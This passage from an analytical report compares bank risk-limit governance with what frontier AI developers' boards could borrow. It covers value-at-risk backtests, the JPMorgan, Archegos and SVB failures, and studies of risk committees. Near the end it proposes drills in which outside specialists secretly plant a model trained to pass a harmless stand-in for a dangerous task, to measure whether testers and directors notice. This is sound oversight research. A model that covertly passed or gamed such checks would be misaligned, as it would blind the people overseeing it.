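US regulators have since begun to loosen these rules. In December the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for the heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, while keeping the power to include smaller banks whose operations are highly complex or unusually risky. The change would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC proposes higher threshold for applying heightened standards*. The OCC's (2026) list of bulletins for 2026, which runs to December 2, includes no final rule. The 2014 standards therefore appear to remain in force at the old threshold, though banks between the two thresholds have good reason to expect to be exempted.

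Other changes are already final. In March 2026 the OCC withdrew its recovery planning guidelines, which had required banks with at least $100 billion in assets to prepare for severe stress (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks*, 2026). In April it barred its examiners from relying on "reputation risk", a category that the Financial Stability Board wants risk appetite statements to cover.

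The most important change for risk appetites came in August 2026, when the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the new standards also limit supervisory lookbacks. Examiners will probably now find it harder to object to a poorly drafted appetite statement, or to a board that only skims it, unless they foresee a large financial loss.

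In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order. The OCC (2026) tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, but should count AI's contribution to the risks they already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. A board "may establish" an AI risk appetite, and nothing in the framework is enforceable, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

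This approach is reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, since bad decisions will show up as unpaid loans or discrimination complaints, and the bank already has limits for both. It would work much less well for a frontier developer, because mass harm to strangers doesn't fit any of a bank's usual categories.

### A limit that can be checked

The best-tested risk limit in finance uses value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should only rarely exceed. If a trading desk has a one-day value at risk of $50 million at 99% confidence, the bank expects it to lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks often calculate value at risk by working out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days and taking roughly the fifth-worst result. The board can set a limit of, say, $60 million, and the risk department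 can check every morning whether the desk is within it.

The limit is useful only if the estimate is accurate, and the bank can check that with a backtest. Each day it compares the desk's actual result with the value at risk it calculated the evening before. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate 99% estimate should produce about 2.5 exceptions.

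The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international bank standards, turned this into a rule in 1996. Banks that used their own models had to hold capital of at least three times their value at risk (measured over ten days and averaged over recent months), and more if the model produced too many exceptions. The last three columns of the table show how likely each result is if losses truly exceed the estimate on 1%, 2% or 4% of days, assuming that days are independent.

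| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier (1996) | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% | 3% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% | 43% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | under 0.1% | 3% | 54% |

An accurate model has an 11% chance of landing in the yellow zone through bad luck, so the supervisor considers the bank's explanation before deciding how to respond to a yellow result. The supervisor presumes that a model in the red zone is wrong, because an accurate one almost never lands there by chance. The test is weaker at catching small errors. If the bank's losses exceed the model's estimate twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of a green result.

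Even so, this rule comes close to meeting all four conditions, which few limits in any industry do. The number is precise, the market produces a new measurement every day, the supervisor sees the results, and a bank with a bad model has to hold more capital.

The backtest counts how often losses exceed the estimate but ignores how large they are. A portfolio that earns a little on 249 days and loses $2 billion on the last has one exception, so it stays in the green zone. After the crisis, many firms admitted to the Senior Supervisors Group that value at risk based on a short history didn't capture the extreme outcomes they needed to plan for. Later Basel rules base capital on the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes, though they keep the backtest. So even with daily data, value at risk limits ordinary losses well but tail risk poorly. A frontier developer's board has to worry mainly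 about tail risk, and it doesn't have daily data to work with.

### JPMorgan, 2012: a new model halves the risk

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, contracts whose value changes with the perceived risk that companies will default. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the most detailed account in March 2013.

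In January 2012 the portfolio's growth pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million. Senior executives approved a temporary increase to $140 million because the Chief Investment Office was about to adopt a new model. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although nobody had reduced the positions. The traders kept buying, and the portfolio's face value rose from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March.

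JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. That error probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

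A backtest would have exposed the new model eventually. If daily results follow a bell curve, a model that reports half the true value at risk will produce exceptions on about 12% of days instead of 1%. At that rate, it would take about 40 trading days on average to reach the five exceptions that put a model in the yellow zone. Counting from the end of January, that would be the end of March, when the bank already held the positions that caused its losses.

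The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits, not just value at risk, in the first four months of 2012. The portfolio exceeded one limit, on its sensitivity to the price of credit risk, by more than 1,000%. Managers, risk staff and traders received regular reports of the breaches, but mostly ignored them or raised the limit.

The bank therefore met the conditions of precision and, until managers replaced the model, measurement, but it failed on enforcement throughout. Reporting partly worked, since the breaches reached management, but a committee of JPMorgan's independent directors found that executives hadn't told the board's risk committee about the portfolio's problems in time. The OCC, which supervised the bank, had about 65 examiners working inside it and received routine reports listing the breaches, but didn't investigate them. US and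 British regulators later fined the bank about $920 million.

The Senior Supervisors Group had described a bank that handled the same problem well. At the height of the financial crisis, its traders broke their value-at-risk limit and asked for a higher one. The board's risk committee refused, and its chair discussed progress with the chief risk officer every week until the traders were back within the limit. Both banks had a precise limit and knew that traders had broken it, but only at this one did directors hear the request for a higher limit and refuse it.

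### Credit Suisse and Archegos, 2021: a breach that everyone could see

Archegos Capital Management was a private firm that invested the fortune of one trader, Bill Hwang. It made huge bets on a few shares through swaps, contracts under which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and collects any loss. The client leaves a deposit, called margin, and if losses exceed it and the client cannot pay, the bank bears the rest. In March 2021, several of the shares Archegos had bet on fell sharply, it defaulted, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

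The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos for a special committee of the bank's board and published its report in July 2021. Credit Suisse had limited its potential exposure to Archegos, the amount it might lose in a bad market if the client defaulted, to $20 million. During 2020 the measured exposure was more than ten times that limit. The bank had also let Archegos put up margin of only about 7.5% on its swaps, far less than before, while Archegos's positions grew to over $20 billion.

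Managers at Credit Suisse knew about all this and asked Archegos to accept margin that would rise with risk, but Archegos repeatedly put off the conversation. A committee for reviewing risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and didn't discuss it again until March 2021. In the final weeks, while Archegos was still ignoring the proposal for higher margin, the bank paid it about $2.4 billion in gains on its swaps, as the existing contract required. Credit Suisse had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020.

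Paul, Weiss found no fraud, and blamed "a fundamental failure of management and controls". The bank's systems had produced the right warning months in advance. The staff who saw it did not report it to the bank's most senior executives until very late, and nobody with authority over the client relationship forced the exposure down. Precision and measurement were adequate, but reporting failed above the level of the business, and enforcement failed completely.

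The case also shows why a limit needs a fixed response to a breach. Credit Suisse could have demanded more margin under the contract or refused new trades, but either step risked losing a client the business wanted to keep. Without a rule for what to do at, say, twice the limit, staff had to decide each week whether to upset Archegos, and each week it seemed reasonable to wait a little longer.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023: changing the assumption

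Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. On March 9, 2023, after the bank announced a loss on a sale of bonds, customers withdrew more than $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure in April 2023.

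The bank had a limit on how much a rise in interest rates could reduce its economic value, meaning the value of its assets minus its liabilities. It had broken that limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers responded by changing the model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which brought the modeled loss back within the limit.

An assumption about how long customers keep their deposits can determine whether a bank is within its risk limit, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of bonds that would lose $12 billion if interest rates rose by two percentage points. Its deposits would become more valuable, because customers would be lending to the bank at below the market rate. If the bank assumes that customers stay for two years on average, this advantage is worth about $4 billion and the net loss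 is $8 billion. If it assumes four years, the advantage is worth about $8 billion and the net loss is $4 billion. The bank would therefore exceed a $6 billion loss limit under the first assumption but not the second.

The Federal Reserve found that the evidence for the new assumption was poor, and the run on the bank soon showed how quickly depositors could leave. Managers had also removed hedges, contracts that would have gained value as rates rose, because they worried about short-term profit. For about eight months of 2022 the bank had no chief risk officer, the one person whom the 2013 principles make responsible for the integrity of risk measurement. Executives' bonuses depended on earnings and shareholder returns, not on risk.

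The clearest failure was in measurement, which failed because the people subject to the limit controlled the method. Reporting was also inadequate. The Federal Reserve concluded that directors did not get adequate information from management about the bank's risks and did not hold management accountable for handling them.

The review also criticized the Federal Reserve's own staff for being slow to see how serious the problems were and slow to make the bank fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supporters of the August 2026 rule can fairly cite this, since a long list of findings about governance and process did not save the bank, and a supervisor who concentrated on interest-rate risk might have. But the vacancy in the chief risk officer's post was a governance problem, and it left nobody in the right position to challenge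 a convenient assumption about deposits.

### Australia, 2019: outside the appetite for years

The three banks lost money on traded assets, where a breach can at least be measured in money. Non-financial risk, the risk of harm from broken rules, faulty systems or the mistreatment of customers, is closer to AI risk. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services, examined how the boards of seven large financial firms, including Australia's four biggest banks, oversaw this kind of risk. Its corporate governance taskforce reviewed the firms' internal documents, interviewed directors and executives, and reported in October 2019.

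Commonwealth Bank, one of the seven, had already had such a failure. It installed machines that accepted cash deposits, and because of a system error it failed to report more than 53,000 large deposits to the authorities on time. Criminals used the machines to launder money. In 2018 the bank agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million. Until then, no trading desk had lost money on the deposits, so the bank's daily results gave directors no reason to worry.

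The regulator found that managers often operated outside the board's approved appetite for non-financial risk, especially compliance risk, for months or years. The boards had risk appetite statements and, in many cases, reports showing that the firm was outside its limits, but they didn't insist that managers bring it back within them. Important information was often buried in long, dense board papers, and many of the measures for compliance risk gave directors only a partial picture or showed failures that had already happened.

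Directors had less excuse for this than it may seem, but they also had fewer tools than the board of a trading bank. A trading desk can usually sell its positions within weeks, while a bank with a faulty compliance system may need years to replace it. Until then, the bank can only get back within its risk appetite by stopping the activity, for example by switching off the deposit machines. If directors won't do that, the bank stays over its limit while it waits for repairs that may run late. A more useful appetite statement would set a deadline and name the activity the firm will stop if it misses that deadline.

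A frontier developer is in much the same position. If tests show that a model gives too much help with a dangerous task, the company has no market where it can sell the excess risk. It can delay or restrict the model, or release it and promise better safeguards later. The Australian boards mostly made the equivalent promise, even though the harms they were considering had happened before and regulators were known to punish them.

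This makes the Australian review the most worrying of these records for anyone who hopes that AI boards will enforce their limits. It is also better evidence than an inquiry into one disaster, because the regulator examined seven firms side by side and none had collapsed. But the seven were not a random sample, since the review followed a public inquiry into misconduct across Australian finance and several of them had been at the centre of it.

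### What an AI company's board can borrow

The most transferable lesson is about who controls how risk is measured. At JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, managers didn't have to persuade the board to accept more risk, because a new model or assumption made the existing risk look smaller. An AI developer has many similar choices, such as which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and which results count as a pass. A board that sets the limit but lets the product team choose the test does little to limit risk. It could require its own committee to approve any change to the test, and have staff run the old and new versions side by side for a while. At JPMorgan, this comparison would have shown $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one, for the same portfolio on the same day.

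Guidance from US banking regulators in 2011 told banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers. It was already in force when JPMorgan adopted its faulty spreadsheet. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with guidance that takes what the OCC (2026) calls a risk-based approach. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which are the hardest models to validate. The OCC covers them instead in its November framework, which is softer and unenforceable.

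Banks' protections against a failed limit are much harder for frontier AI developers to copy. JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion and still reported a record profit for 2012, because its capital and other businesses could absorb the loss. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, a deposit insurance fund that all insured banks pay into covered the losses, which the fund's managers initially estimated at about $20 billion. Frontier developers have no such fund. A bank's board that sets its limit slightly too high can also correct it the next year after losing money, but a frontier developer's board may not get a second chance.

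The other large difference is that banks have resident supervisors, who can demand limit reports and interview risk staff, while AI developers have no equivalent. This disadvantage is easy to exaggerate, since the OCC's examiners overlooked the breaches at JPMorgan and the Federal Reserve reacted slowly at Silicon Valley Bank. But examiners also give managers a reason to record breaches honestly, because managers expect an outsider to read the minutes. Most of what is known about these failures comes from records that banks kept partly because supervisors required them.

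All of this evidence is seriously biased, because investigators write long reports about disasters and almost never about limits that worked. Suppose 100 banks break a limit, and 40 raise it while the other 60 reduce their risk. Two of the 40 later suffer huge losses, as does one of the 60. Someone who read only the three inquiries would learn that two of the three banks had raised their limits, but not that 38 others had done so without huge losses, and could therefore overestimate the danger of raising a limit. In this example, raising the limit did triple the risk of huge losses, from 1.7% to 5%, but readers couldn't work that out from the inquiries alone because nobody investigated the other 97 banks.

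The same bias can make risk appetites look less useful than they are. The supervisors' 2010 report has only a few lines on the bank that refused to raise its value-at-risk limit, and doesn't name it, while JPMorgan's losses fill hundreds of pages. Inquiries can show in detail how a limit fails, but researchers would have to compare many banks, including ones where nothing went wrong, to establish how often limits fail or whether banks with stronger risk functions lose less.

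## Statistical studies of risk management programmes and expert directors

Economists have compared hundreds of banks and insurers, including the many where nothing went wrong, and found that companies with well-organised risk management often do better than the rest. Insurers with risk management programmes tend to be worth more, and banks with powerful risk officers had fewer bad loans in the financial crisis. But when a US law forced banks to set up board risk committees, their risk fell no more than other banks' did, and US banks with more financial experts among their directors took more risk before the crisis.

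Most of these studies use regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one feature of a company while holding other measured features, such as size, constant. A regression can't hold unmeasured features constant, such as how cautious the chief executive is. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from this limitation.

### Are companies with risk programmes worth more?

Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011), in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, studied publicly traded US insurers. They measured each insurer's value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Insurers that used enterprise risk management were worth roughly 20% more than those that didn't.

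A 20% difference in Q is too large to be the effect of risk management alone. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of assets, owes $8 billion to policyholders and others, and has shares worth $3 billion (the numbers are invented). Researchers usually calculate an insurer's Q as the value of its shares plus its debts, divided by its assets, which here gives 1.1. If Q rises by 20% to 1.32, the shares must be worth $5.2 billion, an increase of 73%. If a risk management programme raised the value of shares that much, boards would need little pressure from supervisors to adopt one.

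Because insurers choose whether to adopt a risk management programme, Hoyt and Liebenberg modelled that choice together with the insurer's value. In the 2010 version of the study, they report that adopters tended to be larger, have more institutional shareholders and carry less debt. Their method tries to correct for such differences, but the correction depends on correctly modelling why insurers adopt. If talented managers both introduce risk programmes and write more profitable policies, the estimated effect of risk management may still include some of the value those policies add.

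In *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?*, McShane, Nair and Rustambekov used a better measure of quality, the grades that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had begun to give insurers for their risk management. This let them compare good programmes with mediocre ones. Firm value rose as insurers got better at traditional risk management, which handles each type of risk separately. It did not rise further for insurers whose grades showed that they had gone on to manage all their risks together. This weakens the case for enterprise risk management, since managing risks together is its central idea. However, the grades were new, so the study couldn't follow insurers for long, and an agency may grade a company generously because the company is already doing well. Among European insurers, those with high-quality risk management had a Tobin's Q about 6.5% higher than the rest,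 a more plausible difference than 20%.

Other studies follow the same company before and after it adopts a risk management programme. Researchers often use the announcement of a chief risk officer as the adoption date. Among 106 companies that made such an announcement, some had steadier earnings afterwards, but most financial measures barely changed.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because companies don't hire risk officers at random moments. *An Empirical Investigation of the Characteristics of Firms Adopting Enterprise Risk Management* finds that companies with more debt, more volatile earnings and poor share performance are more likely to appoint one. These companies look very different from the large, lightly indebted insurers in Hoyt and Liebenberg's study, so adopters are not all better-run companies, and some adopt these programmes because they are in trouble. Bad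 years are partly bad luck, so a company that hires a risk officer after one will probably do better the next year whatever the officer does.

The job title is also a crude marker of a risk management programme. A new chief risk officer may be replacing an old one or doing the same job under a new title, while other companies run a full programme without announcing such an appointment. Suppose a real programme raises a company's value by 10%, and that 60% of companies with the title have one, but so do 20% of companies without it. A study comparing the two groups would find a difference of only 4%. A weak result may therefore mean that the programme does little or that the researchers couldn't tell which companies had one.

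Grace, Leverty, Phillips and Shimpi got around this in 2015 by using detailed information on what insurers did. According to the abstract in the American Risk and Insurance Association's *2025 Robert I. Mehr Award* (2025), insurers improved their operating performance by having dedicated risk managers and by using models that estimate how much capital they need to survive extreme losses. Having the risk manager report to the board or the chief executive also increased an insurer's value. Findings this detailed are more useful to a board than an average premium for "having ERM", since a board has to decide which parts to pay for.

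### Powerful risk officers and bad days

Company value is an indirect way to judge a programme whose purpose is to control risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at risk itself. They studied 72 large listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and scored the strength of each group's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts:

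- whether the group had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average one

They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average bank and one that just makes the top sixth) had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. That would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks with strong risk functions before the crisis also had fewer bad loans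 and higher profits during it.

The 13.2% comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it. A temporary increase in caution might, because after a bad experience a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time, without the promotion causing the cut. Ellul and Yerramilli think this does happen and is very hard to separate from a true effect, although their further tests suggested that it wasn't the whole explanation. They also found little sign that banks learn from losses. Banks that had high tail risk in 1998, when Russia's financial crisis hit markets, later strengthened their risk functions no more than other banks did.

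"Tail risk" in this study means losses that occur on about a dozen trading days a year. The measure is sensible for shareholders, and such losses are frequent enough for statistical analysis, but nobody knows whether the arrangements that reduce the loss on a bad day by half a percentage point also make a catastrophe less likely.

Most of the score measures the risk officer's standing, which may matter more than whether a bank has one. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) describe research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to take more risk with derivatives between 1995 and 2010. Pernell and colleagues attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be reckless. Marshall and colleagues have a similar worry, that limits push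 managers into other risks. The finding need not contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, since every bank in their sample had a risk officer of some kind by 2008, but over the whole period they studied, the officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared the share returns of 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008 to test whether it matters whom the risk officer reports to. Banks with a risk committee, or with the risk officer on the executive board, did no better than others. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors did significantly better, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse.

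The theory of independent information channels predicts this result, which would be very useful if it rested on more banks. Aebi and colleagues found reporting lines for only 85 banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. Returns in the full sample varied so much (with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points) that the average returns of seven banks and six banks drawn at random would differ by 20 points or more about a third of the time. Aebi and colleagues controlled for size, capital and other features, which removes some of this noise, but thirteen banks are still very few. Grace and colleagues, who studied insurers, found a benefit from either reporting line.

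### When the law requires a risk committee

*Risk governance* is the only one of these studies that deals with risk appetite directly. It examines US banks that adopted board-level risk appetite practices after regulators intervened, and reports that adopters performed significantly better and had lower tail risk. On its face, this is the best statistical support for written risk appetites.

The timing makes the result hard to interpret. Banks adopted these practices in the years after the crisis, when markets were calming down and regulators were imposing many other reforms, so risk was falling at banks with and without the practices. Banks also had some choice over how seriously to take the exercise. And a bank counts as an adopter whether or not anyone enforces its risk appetite, so the Australian boards that let their firms operate outside the approved appetite for months or years would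 have counted too.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something closer to an experiment. Rules under the Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already complied, so if the requirements reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to change.

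Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical daily swing in share price falls from 3.0% to 2.0% at banks that had to add a committee, and from 3.2% to 2.1% at banks that already had one. The second group's swing falls by 1.1 percentage points without any change in its committees, so the 1.0-point fall in the first group can't be credited to the new committees. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

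The real data looked much like this. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that risk fell sharply after 2010 at both kinds of bank, and slightly more at those that already had a committee. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it that had no committee, reasoning that a bank with $11 billion is much like one with $9 billion except for the legal requirement. Again they found no effect.

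The team later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the test with different measures and methods, reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). The requirement was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant change in 83%. If the requirement had no effect and each test used the usual 5% significance level, about 2.5% of results would show significantly lower risk by chance, so the 3% is no evidence of a benefit.

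This is the best design in the field, but it relied on few banks. In the 2019 version, only 14 banks had to add a committee and only four had to add a chief risk officer. Risk at those four seemed to rise by 23% of the typical bank's volatility, but the effect was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. The comparison group was also imperfect because its risk had risen more during the crisis and so had further to fall afterwards. This would make the new committees look worse than they were.

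Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, point out that a bank that mostly makes ordinary loans can follow its risks through its accounts, which an audit committee already checks. A separate risk committee helps mainly when the bank is large and complex and relies on measures such as value at risk. They found that large, complex banks were more likely to have set one up before Dodd-Frank required it. Studies of the law therefore mostly measure what a committee does for banks that had decided they didn't need one.

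Stulz and colleagues studied banks from 2003 to 2018, separating those that added a risk committee because of the law from those that added one voluntarily. Banks that were required to add a committee had no less risk afterwards. Banks that added one voluntarily had lower tail risk, though their share prices were more volatile overall. The members' expertise also seemed to matter. If half the members of a voluntary committee had risk expertise, rather than none, the bank's share of non-performing loans was 0.25 percentage points lower, against an average of 0.5% for banks with committees in 2006. But banks that choose to form a committee and fill it with experts may simply be run by careful people, which could explain these results. In the financial crisis, the 24 large banks that already had a risk committee in 2006 fared no better than the 37 that didn't.

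A good committee might not reduce risk, because a board that trusts its risk measurements may reasonably let the bank take more risk in exchange for higher returns. Stulz and colleagues therefore also looked at shareholders' return per unit of risk, which was higher at banks with expert voluntary committees. This is a fair test of a bank's committee from the shareholders' point of view, but it would be a strange one for a committee that oversees the risk of mass casualties, since the people exposed to that risk don't receive the return.

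Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees at financial firms, 14 of them at banks. All who answered the question said that they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, often by phone between meetings, and none described a chief executive obstructing this contact. That is encouraging, since Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that a strict board needs this kind of direct access. But the chairs also rated their disagreement with management over risk policy at only 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, and said that regulatory matters took up about half of meeting time. Little disagreement could mean that the managers were sensible or that the committees were easily satisfied, and the chairs were not well placed to judge which because they were describing their own work.

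### Do expert directors reduce risk?

Evidence from US banking suggests that boards with more financial expertise oversee riskier banks, though one might expect the opposite. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, studied commercial banks from 2003 to 2008. In the version published in 2014, they report that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the run-up to the crisis. These banks did slightly better than others in good times and much worse once the crisis came. Aebi and colleagues found that, among their 372 banks, those with more directors experienced as bank or insurance executives had worse returns in the crisis, though the link was significant in only some versions of the test.

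Expertise may not have caused the extra risk, since a bank that plans to expand in complicated securities has good reason to recruit directors who understand them. But Minton and colleagues think the experts supported the risk-taking. That makes sense because directors work for shareholders, and expertise helps them see which risks pay off for shareholders, including risks whose worst losses would fall on deposit insurers or taxpayers.

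Evidence from Germany is mixed. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009 and found that those with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. They suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards. But Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, cite their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. The results may differ because the studies compared different levels of knowledge. Some large German banks belonged to regional governments and had politicians on their boards, so a "more competent" board there could mean one with anyone who understood the securities at all.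 The US studies mostly compare boards that already had some financial experience with boards that had more.

The kind of expertise probably matters too. Minton and colleagues counted financial experts, while Stulz and colleagues counted committee members who had sat on another risk committee, worked as a finance chief or treasurer, or held a business or finance degree. Someone who has spent a career making deals and someone who has spent it checking them may both understand a bank perfectly well and still want different amounts of risk. (The degree is a poor marker for either.)

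Evidence on technology experts is thinner and no easier to interpret. Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young (*Journal of Information Systems*, 2016) found that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a security breach, especially if the committee was new. Boards may set up such committees because attackers already target the company, or the committees may help find breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. An AI company whose board started looking harder for dangerous behaviour would probably also record more incidents.

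Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported in 2025 that companies with "digitally and AI-savvy" boards beat their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity, a measure of profit. Successful companies find it easier to recruit sought-after directors, so some of that gap surely existed before the directors arrived. Return on equity is also no guide to whether these boards prevent harm.

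Adding a machine-learning expert to a frontier developer's board should help with measurement, because that person can ask whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. It doesn't ensure that the board will enforce its risk limits. An expert from the industry may have spent years wanting such models to exist, and the bank studies suggest that this kind of director could argue for release more persuasively than a layperson.

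### When an effective limit looks like a bad investment

A deeper flaw in using company value to measure success is that it can leave out harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a release would earn a frontier developer's shareholders $20 billion on average but leave society as a whole $70 billion worse off. If the board had a limit that stopped the release, the company would be worth $20 billion less than it would otherwise have been. An economist who compared it with a rival that had no limit would correctly find that the limit reduced value for shareholders, but the comparison would omit the $70 billion loss to society that the limit prevented.

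Tail risk measured by share prices has a milder version of the same fault, because a share can't fall below zero however much damage the company does to others. This is less of a problem for a hospital group, which can count missed cases of disease directly and ignore any share price it has.

This also limits what the insurance studies can contribute. Even if a well-run programme does add 6% or 20% to an insurer's value, that gives shareholders a reason to want one, but it isn't evidence that a similar programme at an AI developer would protect anyone other than shareholders. A programme that never cost shareholders anything would probably be too weak to protect others.

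### Better experiments

Rules with a size cut-off remain the most promising source of evidence, because companies just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise alike. Researchers can also study what happens when such a rule is lifted. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for a mandatory risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion, which allowed banks between the two thresholds to close theirs. If the OCC carries out its plan to exempt most of the banks covered by its heightened standards, researchers could check whether the exempted banks loosen their limits or respond to breaches more slowly. They would need access to the banks' internal reports.

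Comparing companies just above and below a cut-off doesn't solve the shortage of companies. Balasubramanyan and colleagues abandoned a test of chief risk officers at the $50 billion line because only three banks near it were usable. For rare disasters, there are far too few companies. Suppose a good programme halves the annual chance of a ruinous loss, from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 years of company data with the programme, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A sample of 94 banks, split evenly, would take a century to supply that much data. Six frontier developers, split the same way, would take more than 1,500 years.

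Researchers could learn much faster by studying the steps that come before a disaster. A hospital group with 40 radiology departments could randomly assign 20 of them to send their counts of missed findings straight to the board's quality committee, while the other 20 kept reporting through their managers. Auditors would then re-read the cleared scans in all 40 departments to see which group had reported more honestly. This would properly test the effect of a reporting line, which was not possible with a sample of thirteen banks.

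A frontier developer has only one board to study, but it could test that board repeatedly with drills. Outside specialists could secretly train a model to pass a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and give it to the company's testers along with the usual models. They could then record whether the testers noticed, how many days passed before the directors heard, and what the directors did about it. After twenty drills, the board would have a measure of how often warnings reach it.

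## Surveys and board minutes: what directors know and what they are told

The main finding of recent surveys of directors is that most boards of large US companies now discuss AI, but few have told managers what to measure and report back. Most of the directors surveyed serve at companies that use AI rather than develop it. Surveys can't show how board discussions go, but researchers who read board minutes found that managers almost always gave directors only one option, and that directors rarely disagreed with the chief executive.

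### What boards report doing about AI

In 2025 the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, asked, "Which of the following activities relating to AI oversight has your board performed?" Respondents could tick any of 13 activities. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) gives results for 211 respondents and describes the survey as one of public companies. The 211 almost certainly include private companies, because combining the 146 responses in NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) with the 65 in its *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) gives the same total and the same percentages.

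| Activity | Public (146) | Private (65) | Both (211) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% | 43% | 47% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Audited where the company uses AI | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Established an AI education plan for directors | 18% | 14% | 17% |
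| Established metrics for management reporting | 6% | 15% | 9% |
| Established a technology committee to oversee AI | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Among the public companies, 53 respondents reported a governance framework but only nine reported metrics, so at least 44 boards had a framework without metrics. These boards may still receive figures about AI, but managers probably choose which ones. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their oversight.

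It is just as much a problem that nearly four in five boards had not checked where their companies use AI. A hospital group, for example, can't limit the errors of an AI scan reader if nobody at headquarters knows that a department has bought one.

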